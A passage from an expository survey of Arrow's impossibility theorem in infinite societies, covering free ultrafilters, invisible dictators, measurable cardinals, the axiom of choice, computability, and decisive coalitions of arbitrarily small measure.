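The coalitions with finite complement form only a filter on this population, not an ultrafilter as Noguchi describes them. The family contains neither the group of even-numbered individuals nor the group of odd-numbered ones, since neither has a finite complement. A rule based on this filter can therefore fail to produce a ranking. Suppose society ranks x above y exactly when all but finitely many people do, and treats any other pair as tied. Let the even-numbered individuals rank the alternatives z, x, y, and the odd-numbered ones x, y, z. Society ranks x above y, since everyone does, but z is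 tied with both x and y, so ties are not transitive.

We can easily repair the example by using the axiom of choice to extend the filter to an ultrafilter. Noguchi is still correct that some Arrovian rule for this population has no dictator.

In Noguchi's version of this society, only the empty coalition is negligible. Every individual is then an atom, but there are infinitely many, so the theorem about finitely many atoms does not apply and a dictator may or may not exist. A dictator exists exactly when the first n individuals are together decisive for some n, and repeated splitting then finds the dictator among them. Making finite groups negligible excludes the rules with a dictator.

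#### A maximal ideal

An ideal is maximal if, for every recognised coalition, either it or its complement is negligible, but not both. If a coalition is not negligible, its complement is, so the coalition is decisive by weak Pareto. The decisive coalitions are therefore exactly the non-negligible ones, which means the choice of ideal determines which coalitions are decisive. After merging, only the empty coalition and the whole society remain, so society is a single atom.

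In a finite society where every group is recognised, a maximal ideal consists of all the groups that exclude one person. Choosing such an ideal makes everyone else negligible and that person the dictator. Under any Arrovian rule, the coalitions that are not decisive form a maximal ideal.

A maximal ideal need not favour any individual. Suppose the individuals are again 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the planner can observe only finite groups and groups with finite complement. The finite groups now form a maximal ideal, and the groups with finite complement form an ultrafilter. The even-numbered individuals are no longer an obstacle because they are not a recognised coalition. The rule that follows all but finitely many people therefore produces a complete ranking for every admissible profile.

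Mihara shows that this rule treats everyone alike. If individuals exchange rankings in any pattern, the number of people who prefer x to y stays the same, so the result does not change. But the rule achieves this only because its domain requires all but finitely many people to hold the same view on each pair of alternatives. If the planner recognised every group, no Arrovian rule could treat everyone alike. Suppose the even-numbered individuals are decisive and prefer x to y, while the odd-numbered ones prefer y to x. If each even-numbered individual exchanged rankings with the next lower odd-numbered one, society would have to switch from x to y.

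### When infinite overlaps must be decisive

The overlap of any finite number of decisive coalitions is decisive. We might also require this for any infinite sequence of decisive coalitions, a property called countable completeness. It would match countable additivity, under which the union of an infinite sequence of null sets is null. But under countable completeness, there is again a dictator in very many infinite societies.

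If the individuals are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, every coalition is recognised, and only the empty one is negligible, then countable completeness implies that there is a dictator. Without one, no individual would be decisive alone, so for each individual the coalition of everyone else would be decisive. There are countably many of these coalitions and nobody belongs to all of them, so countable completeness would make the empty coalition decisive, which is impossible.

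Repeated halving identifies a dictator even when the individuals are the points of the unit interval, which are too numerous to list in a sequence. Each person's location can be written as an infinite string of binary digits, with one string chosen for anyone who has two. For each position in the string, either the people with a 0 there or the people with a 1 there are decisive. By countable completeness, the overlap of these decisive coalitions, one for each position, is also decisive. It contains at most one person, because the digits determine the location, and it cannot be empty. Its single member is therefore a dictator.

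The argument also works for larger societies, as long as they are smaller than the first measurable cardinal, a notion that grew out of Stanisław Ulam's work in 1930. Suppose a rule has countably complete decisive coalitions but no dictator. No individual is decisive, but the whole society, which is the union of its individuals, is decisive. There is therefore a smallest number κ such that some κ non-decisive coalitions have a decisive union. By countable completeness, κ is uncountable. If we remove any overlaps between these coalitions and treat each one as a single member, we get a new society of size κ. No member of it is a dictator, and the overlap of any fewer than κ of its decisive coalitions is decisive. These decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter, and an uncountable size at which such an ultrafilter exists is a measurable cardinal. The original society is at least as large as κ,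 so a rule with countably complete decisive coalitions must have a dictator in every society smaller than the first measurable cardinal.

Given the axiom of choice, a measurable cardinal would be larger than the set of real numbers, the set of all sets of real numbers, and anything we could reach by repeatedly taking the set of all subsets. The standard axioms of set theory cannot prove that one exists.

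The argument about κ requires the planner to recognise every coalition, because it takes unions of arbitrary collections of coalitions. Without this assumption, the conclusion can fail even for a small society. Suppose the individuals are the points of the unit interval, and the planner recognises only countable groups and their complements. Let a coalition be decisive if its complement is countable. Then the intersection of any sequence of decisive coalitions is also decisive, but no individual is. The halving argument fails here because the planner does not recognise the two halves.

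The threshold also depends on the axiom of choice. The axiom of determinacy, which concerns infinite games, contradicts it. Under determinacy, the smallest uncountable size, ℵ₁, is already measurable, so a society of that size can have a countably complete family of decisive coalitions and no dictator.

This is relevant to a debate about which results on infinite societies matter to economics. Hildenbrand's criterion is that such results should give useful information about the finite populations that approach the infinite one. As a rough test for this, Litak proposes that the mathematical principles involved should be compatible with the axiom of choice and, separately, with the axiom of determinacy. *There can be equitable social welfare orders but no fair voting system* (2026) gives a counterexample, the principle that a society of size ℵ₁ has an ultrafilter that no individual generates.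 Both axioms imply this principle, so it passes the test, but its economic meaning is doubtful. Litak himself calls the test imperfect.

If an Arrovian rule on the unit interval ignores null sets, its decisive coalitions cannot be countably complete, so some infinite sequence of them has an intersection that is not decisive. If they were countably complete, the halving argument would again produce a decisive coalition with one member. But a single member has measure zero, and no negligible coalition is decisive.

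## Infinite societies and invisible dictators

Repeated splitting finds a dictator in a finite society because it must end with one person. In an infinite society it need not end, and Peter Fishburn proved in 1970 that for any infinite set of voters and any finite set of at least three alternatives, some Arrovian rule has no dictator. According to *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, Julian Blau apparently knew this by 1960 but never published his proof. Fishburn's theorem uses Arrow's original conditions, so only the empty coalition is negligible.

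Fishburn used a finitely additive measure that gives every coalition a size of 0 or 1 and each individual a size of 0. Society ranks x above y when the people who prefer x have size 1. The coalitions of size 1 form a free ultrafilter, meaning one that no individual generates. Kirman and Sondermann credit this observation to Don Brown and add that Fishburn later made it too.

### The ultrafilter rule

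Let U be a free ultrafilter on an infinite set of voters. The ultrafilter rule ranks x above y exactly when the coalition of voters who strictly prefer x to y is in U. Equivalently, it ranks x at least as high as y exactly when the coalition of voters who do so is in U. These definitions agree because the voters who rank x at least as high as y are those who do not strictly prefer y to x, and for every coalition, U contains either it or its complement, but not both.

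We can check Arrow's conditions directly:

- Completeness: any profile divides the voters into those who prefer x, those who prefer y and those who are indifferent. Exactly one of these three coalitions is in U, and society ranks x above y, below y or level with y accordingly.
- Transitivity: suppose society ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. The voters who agree with the first ranking form a coalition in U, and so do those who agree with the second. Their overlap is also in U, and everyone in it ranks x at least as high as z. The coalition of all voters who do so contains this overlap, so it is in U too.
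- Weak Pareto: if everyone prefers x to y, the coalition that prefers x is the whole society, which is in U.
- IIA: society's ranking of x and y depends only on which voters prefer x and which prefer y.
- Non-dictatorship: no single-member coalition is in U, so for each voter, the coalition of everyone else is. If one voter prefers x to y and all the others prefer y to x, society ranks y above x.

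Each check involves at most three alternatives, so the rule also works when there are infinitely many.

A free ultrafilter contains no finite coalition. If it did, repeatedly splitting that coalition would produce a dictator. A rule without a dictator therefore cannot have a decisive committee of even a million people. If all but a million people prefer x to y, society ranks x above y.

### Even or odd

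In an infinite list of voters numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, either the even-numbered or the odd-numbered voters are decisive, but Arrow's conditions do not determine which. Swapping the roles of the two groups turns a rule that makes one group decisive into a rule that makes the other decisive and satisfies the same conditions. If the even-numbered voters are decisive, then either the multiples of 4 or the remaining even numbers are decisive, and the conditions again do not determine which.

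*Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* describes this as a worry about interpreting Fishburn's theorem. All but finitely many voters clearly form a majority of an infinite society, but there seems to be no reason to call the even-numbered voters a majority rather than the odd-numbered ones.

We can avoid the choice if society may leave some pairs unranked. Bossert and Suzumura show that the decisive coalitions of a transitive rule then need only form a filter. For example, society could rank x above y when all but finitely many voters do, and leave the pair unranked when neither alternative has such support, as when the even-numbered voters disagree with the odd-numbered ones. In *Filters in Abstract Aggregation with Infinite Sequences of Signals*, Cato, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) study similar rules for ballots, judgments and pieces of information as well as preferences.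 Their rules approve a signal when every member of some coalition in a chosen filter selects it, and may approve nothing.

### Adding the missing points

Kirman and Sondermann argued that something like a dictator remains under a free ultrafilter, although it is not one of the original voters. To show this, they enlarge the set of voters, much as we enlarge the set of fractions to obtain the real numbers. No fraction equals the square root of 2, but fractions come as close to it as we like.

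We can represent each individual by the ultrafilter that he or she generates, and add the free ultrafilters as new points. A new point "belongs" to the coalitions in its ultrafilter. Ordinary individuals approximate each new point in the sense that, for any finite list of coalitions, some individual belongs to exactly the same ones as the new point. To find such an individual, we take each coalition on the list that is in the ultrafilter, and the complement of each one that is not. All of these sets are in the ultrafilter, so their overlap is too, and it contains infinitely many people, any of whom will do.

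We also have to give the new point preferences. It prefers x to y when the voters who prefer x form a coalition in its ultrafilter. Its ranking is then the one the ultrafilter rule assigns to society, so the new point is a dictator in the enlarged society. Kirman and Sondermann called it an invisible dictator. Armstrong used the same name for the free ultrafilter itself.

Suppose, for example, that there are infinitely many alternatives, numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Voter 1 ranks alternative 1 first, voter 2 ranks alternative 2 first, and so on, and each voter ranks all the other alternatives in numerical order:

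| | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1, 0, 2, 3, 4, … |
| Voter 2 | 2, 0, 1, 3, 4, … |
| Voter 3 | 3, 0, 1, 2, 4, … |
| Society | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, … |

Only voter 3 prefers alternative 3 to alternative 0, and for any two alternatives, at most one voter ranks the higher-numbered one above the lower-numbered one. Society therefore ranks the alternatives in numerical order, whichever free ultrafilter we use, and this is the invisible dictator's ranking. No voter has this ranking, because every voter places some alternative above 0. But higher-numbered voters come closer to it. Voter 100 agrees with it about alternatives 0 to 99, and voter 1,000 agrees with it about alternatives 0 to 999.

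This cannot happen with finitely many alternatives. If there are three, we can sort the voters into at most 13 groups by ranking. Exactly one group is in the ultrafilter, and society adopts the ranking its members share. In every profile, then, infinitely many actual people have the same ranking as the invisible dictator.

### Does an invisible dictator make the rule dictatorial?

Bossert and Suzumura maintain that invisible dictators do not make the rule itself dictatorial, and refer to Hansson's discussion of this. They are right by Arrow's definition, under which a dictator is one individual whose strict preferences prevail in every profile. Under the ultrafilter rule with finitely many alternatives, every profile contains someone who agrees completely with society, but it need not be the same person each time. If everyone else's preferences are changed to oppose that person's, society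 follows theirs instead of his.

In 1988, Alain Lewis used the weaker notion to claim a version of Arrow's theorem for infinite societies with computable preferences. His result gives each profile its own "dictator". Mihara (1997) points out in *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability* that this is much weaker than finding one dictator for all profiles.

The enlarged society has a single point, the invisible dictator, that agrees with society in every profile. Its preferences depend entirely on those of the ordinary voters, like those of Zelig, the committee member who adopts his neighbour's views. If all the voters, or all but finitely many, prefer y to x, the invisible dictator does too. Unlike an ordinary dictator, it can therefore never prevail against everyone else.

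Kirman and Sondermann's reading is therefore better as a description of how power is distributed than as a claim that Arrow's fourth condition, non-dictatorship, fails. That condition rules out decisive individuals, and hence decisive finite groups, but it allows every decisive coalition to contain a smaller decisive one.

### Who the infinitely many voters could be

Mihara suggests two interpretations of infinite societies, which seem remote from actual elections. In one, the voters include all future generations. In the other, finitely many people face infinitely many possible states of the world, and each person in each state counts as a separate voter. His example is an agency that consults experts on whether a new medicine should be available by prescription or only for experiments on animals. The experts are unsure about the benefits of further research and how many lives would be lost,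 so they state their preferences separately for each possibility, without having to estimate probabilities.

Mihara (1999), in *Arrow's Theorem, countably many agents, and more visible invisible dictators*, uses this interpretation to defend rules with invisible dictators. If the voters are people in particular states, a rule that follows the preferences of only some of them may simply be leaving out states that are unlikely to occur. He also suggests that such a rule could be part of a more appealing rule.

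The defence is weaker than it looks, because the rule also ignores people. Suppose there are five experts and, for each one, the planner can recognise the coalition of all voters who represent that expert. These five coalitions divide up the whole society, so exactly one is decisive. If the expert it represents prefers x to y in every state, society ranks x above y even if the other four prefer y in every state. That expert is therefore a dictator among the five, even though no single one of the infinitely many voters is a dictator.

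Interpreting the society as including future generations avoids this problem, since the number of people is then infinite. But the choice between even and odd becomes a choice between real groups. If the planner can recognise women as a coalition, either the women of all generations together are decisive or everyone else is.

### What depends on the axiom of choice

Anyone using the ultrafilter rule must specify an ultrafilter. Bossert and Suzumura note that free ultrafilters cannot be defined explicitly when every group is a recognised coalition. The usual proof that they exist relies on the axiom of choice, which lets us select one element from each of infinitely many sets without giving a rule for doing so. Without this axiom, the standard axioms of set theory are not enough to prove that every infinite set has a free ultrafilter.

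Brunner and Mihara (2000), in *Arrow's Theorem, Weglorz' Models and the Axiom of Choice*, show that the proof of Fishburn's theorem needs the axiom of choice only to obtain a free ultrafilter. The axiom is not needed to prove that the decisive coalitions form an ultrafilter, because each step constructs a profile from finitely many coalitions, or to check that the ultrafilter rule satisfies Arrow's conditions. Without the axiom, Fishburn's theorem is therefore equivalent to the statement that every infinite set has a free ultrafilter, which is strictly weaker than the axiom of choice.

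Brunner and Mihara call a society of two or more people "Arrow finite" if Arrow's theorem holds for it, meaning that every Arrovian rule for it has a dictator. If the axiom of choice holds, these are exactly the finite societies. If it fails, some infinite societies can be Arrow finite too, a result they credit to H. J. Skala.

Other infinite societies have a free ultrafilter even without the axiom of choice. Some models of set theory without choice contain an infinite set that cannot be divided into two infinite parts. If the society is such a set, the coalitions with finite complement form a free ultrafilter, just as they do when a planner can observe only finite groups and their complements.

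Brunner and Mihara's main theorem connects these models to ordinary mathematics, where the axiom of choice holds. It concerns rules that distinguish only finitely many classes of people and give the same result after any exchange of rankings within a class that belongs to a specified collection. A non-dictatorial Arrovian rule of this kind exists exactly when there is a free ultrafilter on the set of individuals in a corresponding model without choice.

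Whether such a rule exists depends on which coalitions the planner recognises and which exchanges we consider. If the planner recognises all coalitions and we allow every exchange, no such rule exists. If one did, one of the finitely many classes would be decisive, and we could divide it into two equally large parts, only one of which would be decisive. Exchanging the two parts could then change the result. Brunner and Mihara regard rules that fail their condition as "empirically meaningless", because we cannot describe them in terms of observable coalitions. Skala concluded more broadly that economists should not treat existence results that depend on the axiom of choice as beyond debate.

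### Why no algorithm can apply the rule

A planner might avoid the axiom of choice by recognising fewer coalitions. In *Arrow's Theorem and Turing computability*, Mihara numbers the voters 0, 1, 2 and so on, and recognises only coalitions for which an algorithm can decide whether any given voter is a member, such as the even-numbered voters. For each pair of alternatives x and y, three computer programs describe a profile by identifying, respectively, the voters who prefer x, those who prefer y and those who are indifferent.

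Mihara calls a rule pairwise computable if, for each pair of alternatives x and y, an algorithm can determine from any such description whether society ranks x above y. He proves that every pairwise computable Arrovian rule has a dictator. The requirement is reasonable for a voting procedure, since it ensures that the result does not depend on who carries out the computation. Every rule meets it when the sets of voters and alternatives are fixed and finite, because a finite table can list the result for every profile.

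*Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* uses the halting problem to show why a non-dictatorial rule cannot have this property. The halting problem is to determine whether a given computer program will ever stop, and no algorithm solves it for all programs.

Given any program P, suppose voter n prefers x to y if P stops within n steps, and y to x otherwise. We can determine voter n's preference by running P for n steps. If P never stops, everyone prefers y, so society ranks y above x by weak Pareto. If P stops, all but finitely many voters prefer x, so society ranks x above y because the rule has no dictator. We could therefore use an algorithm for the rule to determine whether any given program stops.

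A dictatorial rule can avoid this difficulty. If voter 7 is the dictator and society always copies his ranking, we need only run P for seven steps. But not every dictatorial rule is computable, since the rule might use a non-computable method to break ties when the dictator is indifferent.

Computability also depends on how the planner describes coalitions. Suppose the planner recognises only finite coalitions and coalitions with finite complement, and describes each by listing either its members or its non-members. An algorithm can then apply the rule that follows all but finitely many people, because the description shows which kind of coalition it is. A program that only decides membership does not provide this information. In the example with P, we could not write the required list without first knowing whether P stops.

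### A rule built with an oracle

In his 1999 paper, Mihara constructs a non-dictatorial rule for the same society using an oracle. In the theory of computation, an oracle is an imaginary device that correctly answers every question of a specified kind. Mihara's oracle determines whether the set described by a program is finite.

The construction goes through a list of all the recognised coalitions and accepts or rejects each in turn. It accepts a coalition if its overlap with all those accepted so far is infinite. The list might begin as follows:

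| Next coalition | Overlap with the coalitions accepted so far | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | Even numbers | Accept |
| Multiples of 3 | Multiples of 6 | Accept |
| Odd numbers | Empty | Reject |
| Numbers above 1,000 | Multiples of 6 above 1,000 | Accept |
| Numbers below 5,000 | Finitely many multiples of 6 | Reject |

The accepted coalitions form a free ultrafilter. At every stage, infinitely many voters belong to all the coalitions accepted so far, so infinitely many of those voters must be either inside or outside the next coalition we consider. If we reject a coalition, we therefore accept its complement. We never accept a finite coalition, so no individual generates the ultrafilter. Society ranks x above y when we accept the coalition of voters who prefer x to y.

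This gives an explicit ultrafilter without the axiom of choice, but the result depends on the arbitrary order of the list. In the example, the even-numbered voters are decisive because they come before the odd-numbered voters. Reversing their order would make the odd-numbered voters decisive.

Mihara's theorem shows only that applying the rule is no harder than deciding which programs describe finite sets. No algorithm can decide this for every program, even with an oracle for the halting problem, and Mihara does not claim that anyone could carry out the computation. He left open whether some non-dictatorial rule for this society needs only an oracle for the halting problem.

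### The logical strength of Fishburn's theorem

*Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics* examines which axioms are needed to prove Fishburn's theorem for countable societies, in which the voters, the recognised coalitions and the admissible profiles can all be numbered. In reverse mathematics, one starts from a weak system that roughly corresponds to computable mathematics and determines which further axioms a theorem requires.

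Arrow's theorem for finite societies needs no further axioms. Fishburn's theorem for countable societies is equivalent to arithmetical comprehension, the principle that the natural numbers with a given property form a set whenever the property can be defined using arithmetic and statements about all or some natural numbers. One such property is being the code number of a program that eventually stops. Arithmetical comprehension is also equivalent to the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem in analysis, the theorem that every bounded sequence of real numbers has a convergent subsequence.

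Fishburn's theorem for countable societies therefore needs much weaker assumptions than his theorem for societies in which every group is a coalition. The assumptions of ordinary analysis are enough to prove it. But the theorem does require sets that no algorithm can compute, whose existence arithmetical comprehension guarantees. The paper constructs a countable society that has fewer coalitions than Mihara's and that an algorithm can describe completely. It shows that any non-dictatorial Arrovian rule for this society could still be used to solve the halting problem.

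## Decisive groups of arbitrarily small size

If every individual in a society has measure zero, a rule that ignores null sets cannot have a dictator. But Kirman and Sondermann proved that if the society is an atomless measure space, then for every positive number ε, any Arrovian rule for three or more alternatives has a decisive coalition with measure below ε. In such a space, a countably additive measure gives the whole society size 1, and any coalition of positive measure splits into two coalitions of positive measure.

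The theorem also holds for rules that satisfy only Arrow's original conditions, but it can be trivial for them. For example, if a rule copies the preferences of the person at 0.3 in the unit interval, that person is a decisive coalition of measure zero.

### Dividing society into 101 groups

The proof requires dividing society into small, equal parts. *Non-Borda elections under relaxed IIA conditions* (2024) cites Sierpiński's result that, in an atomless society, any coalition contains coalitions of every smaller measure. For any whole number n, we can therefore take a group of measure 1/n from society, take another from the people who remain, and continue until we have n non-overlapping groups of equal measure.

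We choose n large enough that 1/n is below ε. Splitting off one group at a time, as we did with atoms, shows that exactly one of the n groups is decisive.

For ε = 0.01 we need 101 groups, each of measure about 0.0099, because 100 groups would each have measure exactly 0.01. If the members of the decisive group prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x, society ranks x above y although 99% of its members disagree. Repeated halving gives a decisive group smaller than 1% in seven steps, because 1/128 is about 0.0078.

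The argument works however we draw the groups. Suppose we divide people into 101 equal groups by height and again by date of birth, and every combination of a height group and a birth group has the same measure. One height group and one birth group are decisive, so the people who belong to both are also decisive. They have measure 1/10,201, or about 0.01% of society.

We can therefore learn almost nothing about a coalition's power from its size. For any t strictly between 0 and 1, some coalitions of measure t are decisive and others are not. We can build a decisive one by starting with a decisive coalition smaller than t and adding people until it reaches measure t. The complement of a decisive coalition of measure 1 − t also has measure t, but it is not decisive.

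Finite societies behave similarly until the decisive group is a single voter. If we divide 1,000 voters of equal weight into 20 groups of 50, exactly one group is decisive, so 5% of the voters can prevail over the other 95%. Splitting that group repeatedly leads to one decisive voter with 0.1% of the total weight, and no smaller coalition is decisive. A finite society of n equal voters therefore has a decisive coalition smaller than ε whenever n exceeds 1/ε. Kirman and Sondermann's theorem is the limiting form of Arrow's theorem as n grows without limit, so it does well by Hildenbrand's criterion for results about infinite societies.

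### Splitting without end

In an atomless society we can divide group 37 into 101 equal parts, one of which is decisive, and then divide that part in the same way. Each decisive coalition lies inside the one before, and after k rounds the coalition has measure 1/101ᵏ. After five rounds that is less than one part in 10 billion, which is smaller than one person's share of the world's population.

The people who belong to all of these coalitions form a group of measure zero, because the group lies inside the kth coalition for every k and so has measure at most 1/101ᵏ. If the rule ignores null sets, this group is negligible and therefore not decisive. This is consistent with countable additivity, because the measures of the groups that drop out in successive rounds add up to 1, so those groups together include almost everyone.

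On the unit interval we can see where the decisive coalitions gather. If we repeatedly halve the interval and keep the decisive half, the halves close in on a single point, say 0.3. Any interval that extends to both sides of 0.3 eventually contains one of these halves, so it is decisive, however short it is. Such a rule differs from one that copies the person at 0.3:

| Coalition | Rule that copies the person at 0.3 | Rule that ignores null sets and closes in on 0.3 |
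|---|---|---|
| Everyone between 0.299 and 0.301 | Decisive | Decisive |
| The same people without the person at 0.3 | Not decisive | Decisive |
| The person at 0.3 alone | Decisive | Not decisive |

In *Smallness of Invisible Dictators*, Torres describes the invisible dictator of an atomless society as a limit of coalitions of arbitrarily small size. But a single shrinking sequence of coalitions does not determine which other coalitions are decisive. Suppose we number the groups that drop out at successive steps of the sequence. These groups make up the whole society apart from a null set, so either the union of the odd-numbered groups or the union of the even-numbered groups is decisive. The same sequence is compatible with both possibilities.

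### A minimum size for decisive coalitions

Non-dictatorship is a weak condition when each individual has measure zero. Kirman and Sondermann also considered a stronger condition, coalitional non-dictatorship. A rule satisfies it if there is some positive number δ such that no coalition with measure below δ is decisive. The number can be very small, such as one billionth, and can differ between rules.

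No Arrovian rule for an atomless society satisfies this condition. For any δ, applying the theorem with ε = δ gives a decisive coalition smaller than δ.

In a finite society the condition means little unless we specify δ. With 1,000 equal voters, every Arrovian rule satisfies it for δ = 0.001, because every nonempty coalition has at least one voter. By Arrow's theorem, no Arrovian rule satisfies it for any higher δ.

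The impossibility depends on requiring that, whenever society is divided into two sides, one side is decisive. If society may leave pairs of alternatives unranked, it could use a rule that ranks x above y only when all but a null set of people do. Under this rule, no coalition with measure below 1 is decisive. However, any coalition of positive measure can block a ranking, so the rule will leave most contested pairs unranked.

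### Societies that contain atoms

Schmitz (1977), in *A further note on Arrow's impossibility theorem*, considered infinite societies whose measure has atoms. According to *Arrow's theorem, ultrafilters, and reverse mathematics*, Schmitz thought these societies could model large economies with powerful companies or political parties, or with religious, regional or social groups that already act together.

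An atom may be decisive when the measure is countably additive and the rule ignores null sets. If so, every other decisive coalition contains all of the atom except perhaps a null part, so none has smaller measure than the atom.

The other possibility is that no atom is decisive. There may be infinitely many atoms, but their measures add up to at most 1, so we can set aside finitely many large ones and put the rest in one group of measure below ε. We can also divide the atomless part of society into finitely many groups smaller than ε. Society is now divided into finitely many groups, so one of them must be decisive. It is not one of the large atoms, so its measure is below ε.

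In the earlier example, three voters have measure 1/4 each and a crowd has the remaining 1/4. If one of the three voters is a dictator, no decisive coalition is smaller than 1/4, so the rule satisfies coalitional non-dictatorship. If the crowd is decisive, so are arbitrarily small parts of it. The condition therefore excludes small decisive groups only by making one large voter a dictator, although its name suggests that it rules out dictators.

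Cato (2021), in *Preference aggregation and atoms in measures*, examines measures that need only be finitely additive and may have atoms. Under such measures, it matters a great deal how we assign sizes. Suppose the voters are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and an ultrafilter rule without a dictator ranks the alternatives. The decisive coalitions are the same in each row of this table, and only the measure differs:

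| How we measure a coalition | Size of decisive coalitions |
|---|---|
| 1 if it is decisive, 0 if it is not | Always 1 |
| Its limiting share of the first n voters, extended to all coalitions | Some are smaller than any positive number |
| Voter 1 counts for 1/2, voter 2 for 1/4, voter 3 for 1/8 and so on | Some are smaller than any positive number |

The first row shows Fishburn's measure, under which society is a single atom and the rule satisfies coalitional non-dictatorship. In the second row, sorting voters by the remainder when their numbers are divided by 101 gives 101 groups. Each group has measure 1/101, and one is decisive. In the third row, the group of all voters after voter 10 is decisive and has measure 1/1,024. Only the third measure is countably additive.

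Without countable additivity, decisive coalitions can all be large even if there are no atoms. For an Arrovian rule on the unit interval that ignores null sets, we can define the measure of a coalition as half its length, plus 1/2 if it is decisive. This measure is finitely additive, because two non-overlapping coalitions are never both decisive, and their union is decisive exactly when one of them is. It has the same null sets as length. There are still no atoms, since we can split any coalition of positive length into two of positive length. But every decisive coalition has measure above 1/2.

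The proof of Kirman and Sondermann's theorem starts by dividing society into small equal parts, which is impossible with this measure. However we divide society into finitely many groups, one of them is decisive and has measure above 1/2. The measure is contrived, since it gives groups extra weight for being decisive, but it shows that an atomless measure is enough for the theorem only if it is also countably additive.

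### Continuity in place of IIA

Chichilnisky and Heal (1997), in *Social choice with infinite populations*, obtained a parallel result for alternatives that are points in a space such as the plane. In their model, a preference specifies the direction a person would most like to move from each point. Instead of IIA, they require continuity, meaning that small changes in individual preferences lead to only small changes in the social preference.

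The voters are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. If their preferences approach a limit as the numbers increase, society adopts that limit. Otherwise, a free ultrafilter selects one of the sequence's limit points as the social preference. No single voter can affect the result, so there is no dictator. With finitely many voters, the same procedure would adopt the last voter's preference.

Chichilnisky and Heal say that a coalition controls the rule if changing other people's preferences never changes the result. Under their rule, the voters after any given number, such as 10 or 1,000, have control. If the measure is countably additive and society has finite size, these groups become arbitrarily small in measure, as in the last row of the table above, even though each contains all but finitely many people. If the voters are successive generations and later ones have less weight, the group in control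 consists of all generations in the distant future.

An example shows the difference between the limit rule and the ultrafilter rule. Suppose each alternative is a pair of numbers (a, b), to which voter n assigns the value b + a/n. Let x be (1, 0) and y be (0, 0). Every voter prefers x to y, but as n increases, the preferences approach a limit in which only b matters. Under Chichilnisky and Heal's rule, society is therefore indifferent between x and y.

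The ultrafilter rule ranks x above y because everyone does. But for any positive b, all but finitely many voters prefer (0, b) to x, so society does too. Society therefore prefers some alternatives arbitrarily close to y over x, even though it ranks x above y. Chichilnisky and Heal use a similar example to show that the ultrafilter rule can turn continuous individual preferences into a discontinuous social preference.

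Their example also shows that their rule violates the Pareto condition, which they claim it satisfies. They define the condition as requiring society to prefer x to y whenever everyone does, but in the example everyone prefers x to y and society is indifferent. They overlook in their proof that a limit of strict preferences may be a tie. In this case the rule meets only the weaker requirement that society not prefer y to x.

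The continuity of Chichilnisky and Heal's rule also depends on what counts as a small change. Suppose the first n voters have preference q and all later voters have preference p. As n increases, every voter eventually switches to q, but the social preference remains p for every n and becomes q only when everyone has switched. Chichilnisky and Heal avoid a discontinuity by using a stricter definition of convergence, under which these profiles do not approach the one where everyone has preference q. Two profiles are close under this definition only if they are also close at the free ultrafilters, which include the invisible dictator.

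Continuous rules need not put small groups in control. *Topological aggregation of preferences*, by Candeal, Chichilnisky and Induráin, considers continuous rules for a continuum of people. These rules must adopt any preference that everyone shares, and their result must not change when coalitions of equal size exchange preferences. For a broad class of preference spaces, such rules exist exactly when we can continuously shrink the space to a point, and the rules the paper constructs are based on averages. An Arrovian rule cannot treat equal-sized coalitions alike, since only one of the 101 groups is decisive.

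### What kind of control a small group has

A small decisive coalition has more power than a minority that is pivotal in a close vote, because the rule makes the coalition decisive before anyone reports a preference. Of the 101 groups, 100 lose whenever everyone else opposes them, however well they organise, so the theorem doesn't imply that every 1% of society can take control.

A decisive coalition with infinitely many members can determine the social ranking of x and y even when its members disagree. One of the parts into which they divide is itself decisive, so outsiders can affect the ranking only if that part is indifferent between x and y. Which part decides depends on the profile, and it can be arbitrarily small.

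Chichilnisky and Heal's notion of control is stronger than decisiveness because it leaves outsiders with no influence, even over ties. A decisive coalition under an Arrovian rule may lack such control, but every coalition in the ultrafilter has it under the ultrafilter rule, because each one determines the whole social ranking.

If the rule ignores null sets, belonging to a small decisive coalition gives a person no power, since the coalition would be just as decisive without them. We can also add anyone to it without increasing its measure. Everyone in society therefore belongs to some decisive coalition with measure below 1% and is left out of another, so knowing which coalitions are decisive doesn't identify any individual as powerful.

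It may also be impossible to identify the decisive groups. The halving tests that find a dictator in a finite society would find a decisive group with measure below 1% in seven steps, but only if someone can first specify the rule. Consider again the numbered groups that drop out as decisive coalitions shrink towards a null set. For any set of whole numbers, either the groups with those numbers are together decisive or the remaining groups are. The rule therefore defines a free ultrafilter on the whole numbers, and the standard axioms of set theory cannot prove that one exists without the axiom of choice.

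Mihara's oracle construction specifies its decisive coalitions, but it covers only groups whose membership an algorithm can decide. With 1,000 voters, no such restriction is needed. A rule that always copies voter 640 can be stated in one line, and a group of 50 is decisive exactly when it includes that voter.

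## Rules that count groups by size

Arrow's conditions do not depend on the measure of a group, so one of 101 groups of equal measure can be decisive against the other 100. We can make size matter by also requiring that groups of equal measure count equally, but this requirement is incompatible with Arrow's conditions. Rules that count people therefore each violate one of those conditions.

### Equal treatment by measure

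Gomberg, Martinelli and Torres (2005), in *Anonymity in large societies*, proposed that a rule should treat coalitions of equal measure in the same way. That is, if every ranking has the same measure of supporters in two profiles, the social ranking must be the same in both. This resembles anonymity, which requires the result to stay the same when voters exchange ballots.

No Arrovian rule for an atomless society satisfies equal treatment. Divide society into two halves, A and B, each of measure 1/2. Exactly one of them is decisive, say A. If everyone in A ranks the alternatives x, y, z and everyone in B ranks them y, x, z, society ranks x above y. If A and B exchange rankings, society ranks y above x. But half of society holds each ranking in both profiles, so equal treatment requires society to rank x and y the same way in both.

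The condition restricts a rule only if some different coalitions have equal measure. In a society of two voters with measures 0.6 and 0.4, no two coalitions have the same measure, so a rule that copies the larger voter's preferences satisfies equal treatment. Gomberg and colleagues show that their axiom is the natural extension of anonymity when the measure space contains enough coalitions of the same measure.

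We must also choose the measure independently of the rule. If we gave decisive coalitions size 1 and all others size 0, as Fishburn did, the larger side would win under any Arrovian rule, even a dictatorship.

### Anonymity without a measure

Mihara's version of anonymity uses no measure and lets individuals exchange rankings in any pattern. He proves that, in an infinite society, an Arrovian rule can satisfy this condition if and only if the planner recognises no coalition whose members can be paired one to one with the people outside it.

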